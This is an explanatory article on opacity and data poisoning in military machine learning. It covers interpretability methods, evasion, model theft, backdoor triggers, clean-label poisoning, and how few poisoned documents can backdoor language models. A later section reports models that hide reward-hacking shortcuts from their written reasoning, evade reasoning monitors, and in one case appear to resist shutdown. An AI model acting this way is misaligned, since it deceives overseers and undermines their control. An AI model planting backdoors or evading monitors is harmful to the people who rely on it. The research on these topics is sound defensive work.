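# The Black-Box Problem and Data Poisoning in Military Machine Learning

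## What are the black-box problem and data poisoning, and how do they meet in defence?

The black-box problem is the difficulty of knowing how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs, even for the people who built it. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. Civilian researchers usually study the two separately. They meet in defence because armed forces rely on models for tasks that opponents have strong reasons to sabotage, and sabotage is hard to find in a model that nobody fully understands.

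### How a model learns

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training process adjusts. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules instead.

Developers who want a model to label vehicles in aerial images, for example, collect thousands of photographs and pay people to mark what each one shows, such as a tank, a truck or a bus. A computer represents each photograph as a grid of numbers that record the strength of each colour at each point. The model combines those numbers with its parameters to produce a score for every possible label. The parameters start out random, so the first scores are worthless. The training program measures the error between the scores and the human label, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a great many of these shifts, the model labels most of the photographs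 correctly. The developers then test it on photographs they held back from training, and if the results satisfy them, they freeze the parameters and put the model to use.

No one gives the model a definition of a tank. In training, it learns to link the label "tank" to whatever tends to go with that label in the photographs, which may be the turret or the sand around it. Partly for this reason, passing a test in one setting is weak evidence that the model will work in another. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research's policy road map, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), warns against assuming that a system fit for the desert will do equally well in snow. The photographs and labels are also the only instruction the model gets, so anyone who can alter them can alter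 what it learns.

### Understanding a model and disclosing it

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how the system turns one into the other. With the vehicle model, for example, an analyst can see the photograph go in and the label "tank" come out. An engineer can also print every parameter, but that helps little because no single parameter stands for "turret" or "tracks".

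Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that this opacity makes it hard to judge how far a system deserves trust and hard to diagnose its errors. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that nobody can be wholly confident how an opaque military system will behave in a particular deployment, and that uncertainty about how a weapon functions affects which uses of it are permissible. The paper also predicts that transparency will become harder to achieve as systems grow more advanced and train on more data.

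Security researchers use "black box" differently. In a "black-box attack", the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs, which is called query access. In a "white-box attack", the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. Both terms describe the attacker's access, not whether anyone understands the model. An enemy who had every parameter of the vehicle model would still not understand how it reaches its outputs.

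Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs, and also the name of the research that tries to increase it. An explanation is a narrower account of one output or of the model's general behaviour, which engineers often produce with a separate method after training. For the vehicle model, it might be a copy of the photograph with the areas that most affected the label coloured red. Such a picture can be useful, but it can also misrepresent the model, so having an explanation does not guarantee understanding.

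Transparency means disclosing facts about a model to a stated audience. The facts may concern the model's data, design, parameters, defences or explanations. Writers on military AI often use the word to mean understanding as well, which causes trouble because either can exist without the other. An air force could give an ally all the parameters of its vehicle-recognition model without either of them knowing why it mistakes a certain bus for a tank. A contractor could sell a short list of hand-written rules that any engineer would easily understand, and keep the list secret from everyone but the buyer. The audience also matters, because the enemy will see anything that is published but need not learn what a cleared inspector is told.

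### Poisoning, evasion and theft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogues attacks on models in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The catalogue classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Three kinds are most directly relevant to a military model.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | Effect on the vehicle model |
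|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | During training | Control over some of the training data | The finished model contains the attacker's chosen fault |
| Evasion | After training | Control over an input | One altered scene gets a wrong label; the model stays the same |
| Theft (model extraction) | After training | Query access | The attacker gains a working copy, or details of the design or parameters |

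A poisoner may insert new photographs, alter existing ones or change their labels. In some attacks, the poisoner cannot change the labels and can manipulate only the images. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes a hypothetical example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, similar to the vehicle model, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the images used to train a target-identification system. The article reports no actual case of this.

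Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger could be a small white square on a vehicle's roof. The attacker must first alter the training data and later put the square in the scene that the camera records. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control at both stages. The advantage for the attacker is that the model behaves normally on every photograph without the square. An attacker who can access the model's parameters, for instance at a supplier, can alter them directly without touching the training data. NIST calls this model poisoning.

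In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training untouched and changes an input just enough to produce a wrong label, ideally so little that a person would not notice. One standard test on everyday photographs limits the change in any colour value to 4 steps on a scale of 255. Full access to the model makes these attacks stronger, but an attacker without any access can train a substitute model on similar data, find changes that fool it, and expect them to fool the original too. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, regard this route as the most realistic and threatening, because owners guard their parameters and can limit queries, while training data typically come from public sources. The assumption that training data are public fits a commercial image classifier better than one trained on classified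 reconnaissance.

An attacker can steal a model by sending it many queries, recording the outputs, and using the pairs to reconstruct it. The copy is valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it to practise evasion unobserved. An army that captures a drone with the vehicle model on board may not need to query it.

### Where armed forces use models

Most military uses of AI involve no weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues list command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and administration. They add that even back-office systems are exposed to attack, because they contribute significantly to an armed force's ability to mobilise.

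Target recognition is the use closest to the vehicle model. In 2025 the Indian Army patented a system that identifies and classifies targets on radar by comparing live images or signals with stored data. Intelligence analysis uses far more material. During the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, the army fed a model 26 years of recorded Pakistani radio emissions and frequency signatures, and used it to work out which unit operated which equipment.

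A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions to a human who decides. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-known current example. Court filings from June 2026 disclosed that a government version of the chatbot Grok ran inside Maven during operations against Iran. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. At that pace, a person has little time to question any one recommendation.

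In cyber defence, models monitor networks for intruders and help staff respond to incidents. *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil* (Edwards, 2026) reports a related pilot in which AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, take over parts of the security approval process that software must pass before it can run on Pentagon networks. Much of this work is paperwork, but a corrupted agent could help unsafe software gain approval.

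Commercial language models have spread fastest. The Pentagon opened its platform GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it. The two newer assistants may handle sensitive but unclassified material, and Edwards reports plans to extend the platform to higher classification levels. Unlike the vehicle model, these models are trained partly on public text, to which anyone can contribute, including an adversary seeking to poison them.

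### Three claims about looking inside

Suppose an air force buys the vehicle model from a contractor and comes to suspect that someone tampered with the photographs. More accuracy tests will not settle the matter if a backdoor stays silent until its trigger appears. The inspectors therefore want to see how the model works. But whatever they can see, an attacker might see as well, and the measures that protect the model may get in the inspectors' way. This reasoning contains three claims, each of which could hold or fail without the others:

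1. Opacity hides tampering, so defenders want to see inside a model.
2. What defenders can see may also serve attackers.
3. Some defences make a model harder to inspect.

In an early paper on military AI, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) expected combat systems to act so fast that people could analyse most of their actions only afterwards. They wanted military models to keep a record that traces each action or recommendation back to its inputs. They also warned that leading commercial and academic models were few and often public, so an enemy could download one and search it at leisure for inputs that produce wrong responses. Retraining such a model for military work changes only a small part of it, so the weaknesses would probably survive.

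Feldman and colleagues' remedy was to breed network structures that an adversary could not predict, and to keep several different models for the same task. They did not ask whether this would hamper the traceability they also demanded. It might, because a force with five vehicle models of unusual design has five black boxes to examine, and outside researchers will have studied none of them. The paper deals with the manipulation of finished models and does not discuss poisoning by name.

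*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2022), connects the two problems. It argues that judging a model solely by its results is no longer enough, because finding security flaws takes a deep understanding of how the model works. It adds that attackers can exploit any gain in interpretability too, since a deeper understanding of a model would help them craft both evasive inputs and poisoned data. This is the plainest statement of the claim about attackers, but it rests on a few sentences of reflection near the end of the survey, with no experiment behind them. The survey also doesn't distinguish between a published interpretability method, which is available to everyone, and what an air force learns by applying that method to its own model, which can be kept secret.

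NIST's catalogue now gives official backing to two of the claims. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters for hidden, deliberately planted weaknesses as they often can with open-source code. They also state that there are trade-offs between explainability and robustness against attack. However, they give the second point only one sentence with two references, and they describe the full character of such trade-offs as an open research problem. The catalogue is therefore weak evidence that protecting models makes them opaque.

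Being able to inspect a model may also help defenders less than they hope. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), which Shaza Arif wrote in her own name for The Forge, an Australian Defence Department site, notes that explanation methods can expose spurious correlations but do not make a model more robust. If an inspector discovers that the vehicle model responds to white squares, the model still has to be repaired.

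Among these recent statements, the best measurements come from Fenaux and colleagues, who ran nine evasion attacks across 181 image models, some with defences against evasion and some without. On average, attacks worked better when the attacker's substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets on a standard set of small images, undefended substitutes cut accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended targets, the advantage of matching was far smaller, about 5 points even for the weakest defended substitute. Knowing whether a model has a defence can therefore help an attacker, and its owner may gain by keeping this secret. The experiments used everyday pictures and no poisoned data, and they did not test whether understanding a model, as opposed to knowing a fact about it, helps the attacker.

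## Why can developers not explain what their own models decide?

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three largely unrelated reasons why people may not understand a model. A company or state may keep the model secret. The people who deal with it may lack the technical training to follow it. Or the model may be opaque because of what machine learning produces, in which case even an expert with access to every file cannot understand it.

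A contract clause can force the contractor to disclose the vehicle model's parameters if it hides them from the air force, and a course or a good adviser will help an officer who cannot follow the engineers. Neither remedy solves the black-box problem, which is that the engineers themselves have both the parameters and the technical training and still cannot explain why the model called a bus a tank.

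### How training makes a model unreadable

The training program adjusts the vehicle model's parameters to reduce its errors, without measuring whether a person could understand the result. One set of parameters might check for turrets and tracks, while another might classify the same photographs correctly using a combination of colour, texture and shadow that is hard to follow. The program does not favour either set, and far more of the possible sets are hard to follow than easy.

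The vehicle model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculations called units. Each unit takes in numbers, weights them by its parameters and passes one number on. Training does not require the network to use one unit for turrets and another for tracks, as an engineer would like. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by using the same unit for several concepts.

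Two units can represent three concepts if, for example, a turret produces the outputs (1, 0), tracks produce (−0.5, 0.87) and sand produces (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit helps represent all three, so an engineer who reads −0.5 from it cannot tell whether the photograph shows tracks or sand. The next layer can, because it uses both units. To test for tracks, it multiplies each output by the matching number in the tracks pattern and adds the results. The sum is about 1 for tracks and about −0.5 for a turret or sand, so if the layer treats negative sums as zero, only tracks get through. The test works less well when tracks and sand appear together, because their outputs add up to (−1, 0) and the result is only 0.5. This has little effect on the network's performance as long as most photographs contain few of the concepts it represents.

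A real network does the same with thousands of units or more. The engineer starts without a list of the patterns or even the number of concepts to look for.

Developers also learn little from good test results about how a network decides, because networks that work differently inside can score alike. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) examined networks that identify vehicles in MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images of military vehicles. Networks with different parameters relied to different degrees on the ground around the vehicle. This reliance normally goes unnoticed in the standard test, because the ground in the test images resembles the ground in the training images.

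### The tank story and its real counterpart

The best-known example of a network learning the wrong thing is a story about tanks. In the usual version, researchers working for the US Army trained a network on photographs of woods, some with tanks hidden in them. It correctly sorted every photograph the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance on a fresh set. Eventually someone noticed that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

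The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings and finds no original source for any of them. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and about whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow, time of day or film development. In the earliest printed version in the collection, from 1992, the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book published that year, but didn't call it a legend there.

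In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a network that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports, and mentioned no failure. The team's preliminary studies had already described a processing step that removes overall brightness from the pictures. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that the story came from a remark he had made about half a century earlier, at a talk on a tank-finding network. He had suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed this, and people seem to have later retold the suggestion as fact.

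*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that a modern network is unlikely to fail in this way, because developers now even out the brightness of images, shift and flip them during training, and start from networks already trained on huge collections of photographs. That may be right about brightness, but tests on radar images of real military vehicles show that the general danger is greater than the paper suggests.

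Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, took all of those precautions and trained a modern network on MSTAR's ten vehicle types, reaching 99.1% accuracy. Shaya then trained the same kind of network on images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground. Accuracy was still 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the ground evidently contains information about which vehicle is present.

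This does not prove that the first network used the ground, since a network given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 98.5% accuracy. An earlier experiment that Shaya cites tested this more directly. When Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the images given to a network trained on full images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

Shaya's results on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, show how relying on the background reduces accuracy in new scenes. A network trained on two of the scenes recognised 96.8% of vehicles in images held back from those scenes, but 22.8% in the other three. A network given only the vehicles, without the background, reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had made recognition worse. But 30.8% is still poor, and most of the drop must have some other cause. Pretraining a network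 on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either. That network matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on MSTAR and extracted even more information from the background alone.

Researchers had warned about the ground in MSTAR images as early as 2004. They found the problem by changing the images and checking how the answers changed, which did not require reading any model parameters. Many explanation methods build on the same idea.

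### What explanation methods deliver

An explanation method usually takes one input and estimates how much each part of it contributed to the output. This can be enough to reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recounts a 2016 experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. After seeing explanations of the model's answers, almost all participants identified the snow as the reason, and their trust in the model dropped sharply. However, the experimenters had planted one simple fault, of a kind that is easy to spot when the method marks areas of a picture.

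SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used methods. It borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game fairly among players who had cooperated. The players become features of the input, and the winnings become the model's output. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

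The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first bracket weights each set so that the sum equals the average contribution of i over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose the vehicle model's score for "tank" depends on two features, a turret (A) and tracks (B). The score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 0.4, and adding it second raises the score by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. A's share is the average of the two, 0.5. B adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

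That is a fair division of the credit, but it does not determine how the model works. Two other models with different behaviour would receive the same shares:

| | Original model | Model that adds the features up | Model that mostly needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with turret only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score with tracks only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
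| Shapley share of turret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share of tracks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the crew hides the turret under a net, the score falls to 0.3 in the first model, 0.4 in the second and 0.1 in the third. An analyst who has only the shares cannot tell which of these scores will result. The shares can still be informative, and an enemy can also use them to decide what to alter.

The method is also hard to apply in practice. Removing a turret from a photograph leaves a gap that the method has to fill, often with values from other images, and the answer depends on what it uses. The number of sets also doubles with every feature and exceeds a million at twenty features, so most software approximates. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) points out that many methods assume that features are independent, which they seldom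 are. TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, can assign a share to a feature that has no influence on the output.

Developers usually explain an image model's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output, for example in red. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which made the outputs worthless. Maps that reflected the networks' learning should have changed drastically, but the maps from some popular methods barely changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the image, which are present regardless of what the network has learned. Other methods passed the test, so the finding does not apply to all saliency maps.

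Leblanc reproduces a related test with handwritten digits. One network was trained on correct labels and another on random labels, so the second learned nothing about digits, yet the two produced similar maps. A red outline of a tank would look convincing to an officer in either case, and the officer could not tell whether it reflected what the network had learned or only the shapes in the photograph.

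Even a reliable map shows only where the evidence is, not how the model uses it. Leblanc quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who compare this to an estate agent saying that a house's price depends on its roof and backyard without explaining how.

### Models that people can read from the start

In a much-cited 2019 paper, Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and use models that are interpretable by design. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as ages and counts.

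Interpretable models suit some military tasks well. To predict which trucks will break down, a force can use mileage, age and repair records, and a short list of rules might work as well as a large network. Photographs are harder, because a rule about the colour of one pixel is meaningless to a person. Rudin and colleagues list reasoning from earlier cases as one of the things that make a model interpretable, so a vehicle model might show stored pictures with similar turrets to support the label "tank". But if a network measures that similarity, part of the decision is still hard to explain.

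Leblanc's reply accepts much of the criticism of explanations but denies that readable models make them unnecessary. Readable models are often harder to train, and people disagree about what counts as readable. A person can also understand every parameter of a model without knowing which training examples shaped it or which inputs would fool it. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but yield nearly the same best-fit line. Someone who has only the line cannot work out which dataset produced it. This is a serious limit for a buyer worried about poisoning, because the fault may lie in data the buyer never sees.

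Leblanc therefore recommends applying explanation methods to models that are already readable. That seems right where such models perform well enough. For images, radio signals and text, Rudin's argument is more useful as a warning about explanations than as a plan for replacing the networks.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursued both routes at once. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), the concern was that autonomous systems would be of limited use if they could not explain their actions to their users. DARPA planned the program in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe work on more explainable models, interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation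 effective.

The programme's stated goal was that users should understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their systems. Appropriate trust is hard to achieve because an explanation can raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. Google DeepMind has since met this problem when studying how AI can help people check facts. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that evidence gathered by an AI helped the checkers a lot. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

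### What researchers can read in large models

Large language models mix concepts across their units on a far greater scale than the vehicle model does. One tool researchers use to try to undo the mixing is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of many shared units as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name.

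Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind built its interpretability research around this method in 2024. When the researchers tried it on practical tasks, the results were mostly negative, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere. They still publish such tools for outside researchers. One team's results do not show that the method is useless, but these researchers had put a lot of work into it and had good reason to want it to succeed.

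Probes have been more successful. A probe is a small model that learns to detect one chosen thing, such as a request for help with an attack, from the activity inside a large model. Google has used probes against misuse of its Gemini models. But a probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, so it can flag a dangerous request without showing how the large model then handles it.

The same team investigates suspicious behaviour case by case. In one instance, a model appeared to be protecting itself from being shut down, and the researchers traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Such investigations can establish why a model did a particular thing, but they take time and start after someone has noticed a problem. According to Shah and Farquhar, researchers can detect selected properties of a large model and sometimes explain a single incident, but they cannot fully explain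 how the model reaches its decisions. Separate experiments address whether such methods can find deliberate tampering.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Unlike image models, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text resembles an explanation, and the model draws on it as it continues, but it is not guaranteed to include everything that influenced the answer.

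*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes models that learned to exploit hints. For example, a question might mention that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and training rewarded A even when it was wrong. The models learned to choose A, then argued for it on its merits without mentioning the professor. In the vast majority of such cases, a reader would have found no sign in the written reasoning that the hint had caused the answer.

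Shah and Farquhar think that findings like this led people to dismiss written reasoning too quickly. In their view, it is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without it. On hard tasks, they argue, the model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer right, so the text has to contain relevant information. Their team's experiments supported this. People may still not be able to understand that information, although models so far mostly reason in ordinary language. Much routine military staff work is easy for a current model, so the written reasons may be least reliable for the short, plausible answers that a busy officer is most likely to accept without checking.

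Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

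The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while mentioning fewer. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level. Training pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

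OpenAI had earlier reported a similar finding in *CoT Monitoring*, where its researchers used a second model to read an agent's reasoning and penalise cheating. Light pressure improved the agents, but under strong pressure they kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning. The researchers suggested that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on the reasoning and accept worse behaviour to keep it visible. Google follows a similar policy. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company's commitment to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

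Siegel and Turpin took the opposite approach and trained models to admit when a hint had influenced them. The models still used the hints but almost always acknowledged them. The experiments covered only hints in the question, a narrow kind of shortcut, and it is unclear how far the models would also admit to using other kinds. An air force that checks a model by reading its reasoning needs to know how the developer trained that reasoning, because it cannot learn this from the text itself.

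Reading a model's written reasoning may also be becoming less useful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that reading the reasoning of OpenAI's models was an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but warned that changes in training, data or scale could undermine it. A later commentary, *astra is hard to monitor*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's Astra model can do more than its predecessor without writing anything down, and has more control over what it writes. According to thezvi, when Google's Argon has an incentive to evade monitors that read its reasoning, it often can, but doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks.

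## How does data poisoning change what a model learns?

In data poisoning, an attacker makes some of the training data serve a goal other than the developer's. The attack works even when the training program has no fault, because the program fits the model to the poisoned data as usual.

### The formal picture

Let D stand for the honest training data, P for the examples the attacker supplies, and θ for the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest error on everything it receives:

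θ*(P) = the θ that minimises error(θ, on D and P together)

The attacker cannot set θ* directly but can influence it through P, and therefore looks for

the P that maximises gain(θ*(P))

among the changes that are within reach. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, use this two-level form to describe poisoning. What counts as gain depends on the aim. It can be the model's error on ordinary inputs. It can also be success in moving one particular image into a class of the attacker's choice, which is the version that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) sets out.

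The attacker's problem is hard to solve exactly because the value of each candidate P depends on what the model would learn from it, and finding that out in principle requires retraining the model. Early attacks targeted simple models whose training step has an exact solution. For neural networks, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that estimate the outcome of training without running it in full.

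For example, a simple classifier might sort objects into classes A and B by a single measurement, with its boundary midway between the averages of the two classes. Ten A points lie at 2 and ten B points at 8, so the boundary is 5. An attacker adds two false A points at 14. The average of A becomes (10 × 2 + 2 × 14) ÷ 12 = 4, and the boundary moves to (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6. The classifier now assigns B objects that measure between 5 and 6 to A.

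All twenty genuine points still fall on the correct side, so a test on similar data would show no errors. The two false points lie far inside B's region, and the classifier gets them wrong even though it trained on them, which is a clue for anyone who examines the data.

In general, m false points at position x among n honest A points move the boundary by

½ × m ÷ (n + m) × (x − 2)

If the defender discards every value above 8, the attacker can place the two points no higher than 8, and the boundary moves only to 5.5. Without that filter, but with a hundred clean A points instead of ten, two poisoned points at 14 move the boundary only to about 5.12. The poison's effect on this classifier depends on its share of the class, since every clean A point pulls the average back towards 2. This is not always true of neural networks.

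### Three aims

| Aim | What goes wrong | What the attacker needs once the model is in use | Does an accuracy test on clean data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Many ordinary inputs | Nothing | Yes, if the damage is large enough |
| One chosen error | One input, or a few | Nothing, but must know the input in advance | Hardly ever |
| Backdoor | Any input that contains the trigger | A way to put the trigger into the input | Hardly ever |

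The simplest way to degrade a model is to change labels in its training data. Cinà and colleagues report that random changes can do much less damage than well-chosen ones, but that finding the most damaging set of changes is computationally intractable, so attackers have to approximate it. They add that a dishonest contractor could not deliver a model degraded this way, because it would fail the buyer's acceptance test.

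In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how the damage from poisoning grows with the share of training text that is poisoned, ε. They compared each poisoned language model with a matching model trained only on clean text, using perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. If training responded smoothly to poison, a would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

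Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples are the reason. To learn from unusual but legitimate data, a model cannot ignore everything unusual, which also gives the poison more influence. Their theory produces values of a below 2, which would make small doses more harmful than the smooth case predicts.

An attacker who wants one chosen error tries to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. For example, the attacker might want the vehicle model from the earlier sections to label one particular command vehicle as a bus. According to Cinà and colleagues, such an attack is not expected to work on other inputs, even of the same class, so the attacker has to know fairly precisely what the camera will see. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker can add the trigger to any scene later. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging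 from imperceptible patterns in images to words, sentences and writing styles.

### False labels and altered samples

In the simple classifier, the attacker could have created a false A point at 14 either by labelling a B object as A or by altering the measurement of a real A. A reviewer who looks at the object and its label would catch the false label but not the altered measurement. Researchers call an attack that leaves every label correct a clean-label attack.

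In images, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. An attacker can change a photograph of a bus so that the network's units respond to it much as they respond to one particular tank. An honest labeller still sees a bus and labels it "bus". When the network trains on the picture, it also learns to link the tank's pattern of responses to "bus".

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this kind of attack. When the victim reused an existing network to tell dogs from fish without changing its earlier layers, the attack succeeded every time. When the victim retrained all the layers, the attack with 50 altered images succeeded at most 60% of the time. The attack is much harder in this case because the network can learn to separate the altered images from the target again. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural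 Nets* (2019) showed that an attacker can succeed without access to the victim's network, and in some cases without its training data.

Checking labels is therefore a useful defence against careless or dishonest labellers, but it offers little protection against someone who supplies the pictures.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor in neural networks. It describes a user who pays someone else to train a network, tests it on private images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer must produce a network that reaches the required accuracy on clean images but gives the wrong output whenever a trigger appears in the image.

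The two conditions barely conflict. Suppose a classifier uses the measurement x and a second one, t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. It labels an object A if

x < 5 + 10t

Without the trigger, this rule matches the unpoisoned one, with its boundary at 5. With the trigger, the boundary moves to 15, and the model classifies a B object at 8 as an A. In every clean test t is 0, so the tester would see the same results if the 10 were 0 or 1,000. Training produces such a rule because the rule lowers the error on both the clean and the poisoned examples.

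Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in normal images. They tested all 90 ways of making the model misread one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack succeeded at least 99.91% of the time. It worked even when poisoned images made up only a tenth of the training data.

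They then trained networks on photographs of US traffic signs, using a small yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. The backdoored networks misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

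The attack had a weakness that these averages don't show. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the network with the bomb trigger, and by smaller amounts in the other two. A buyer who compared accuracy on each type of sign with that of an unpoisoned network might have become suspicious, but most buyers pay someone to train a network because they don't already have one.

### How much poison does a backdoor need?

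Researchers long measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Earlier experiments on pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, which is an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and its pretraining experiments were the largest on poisoning up to then.

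The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through this text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

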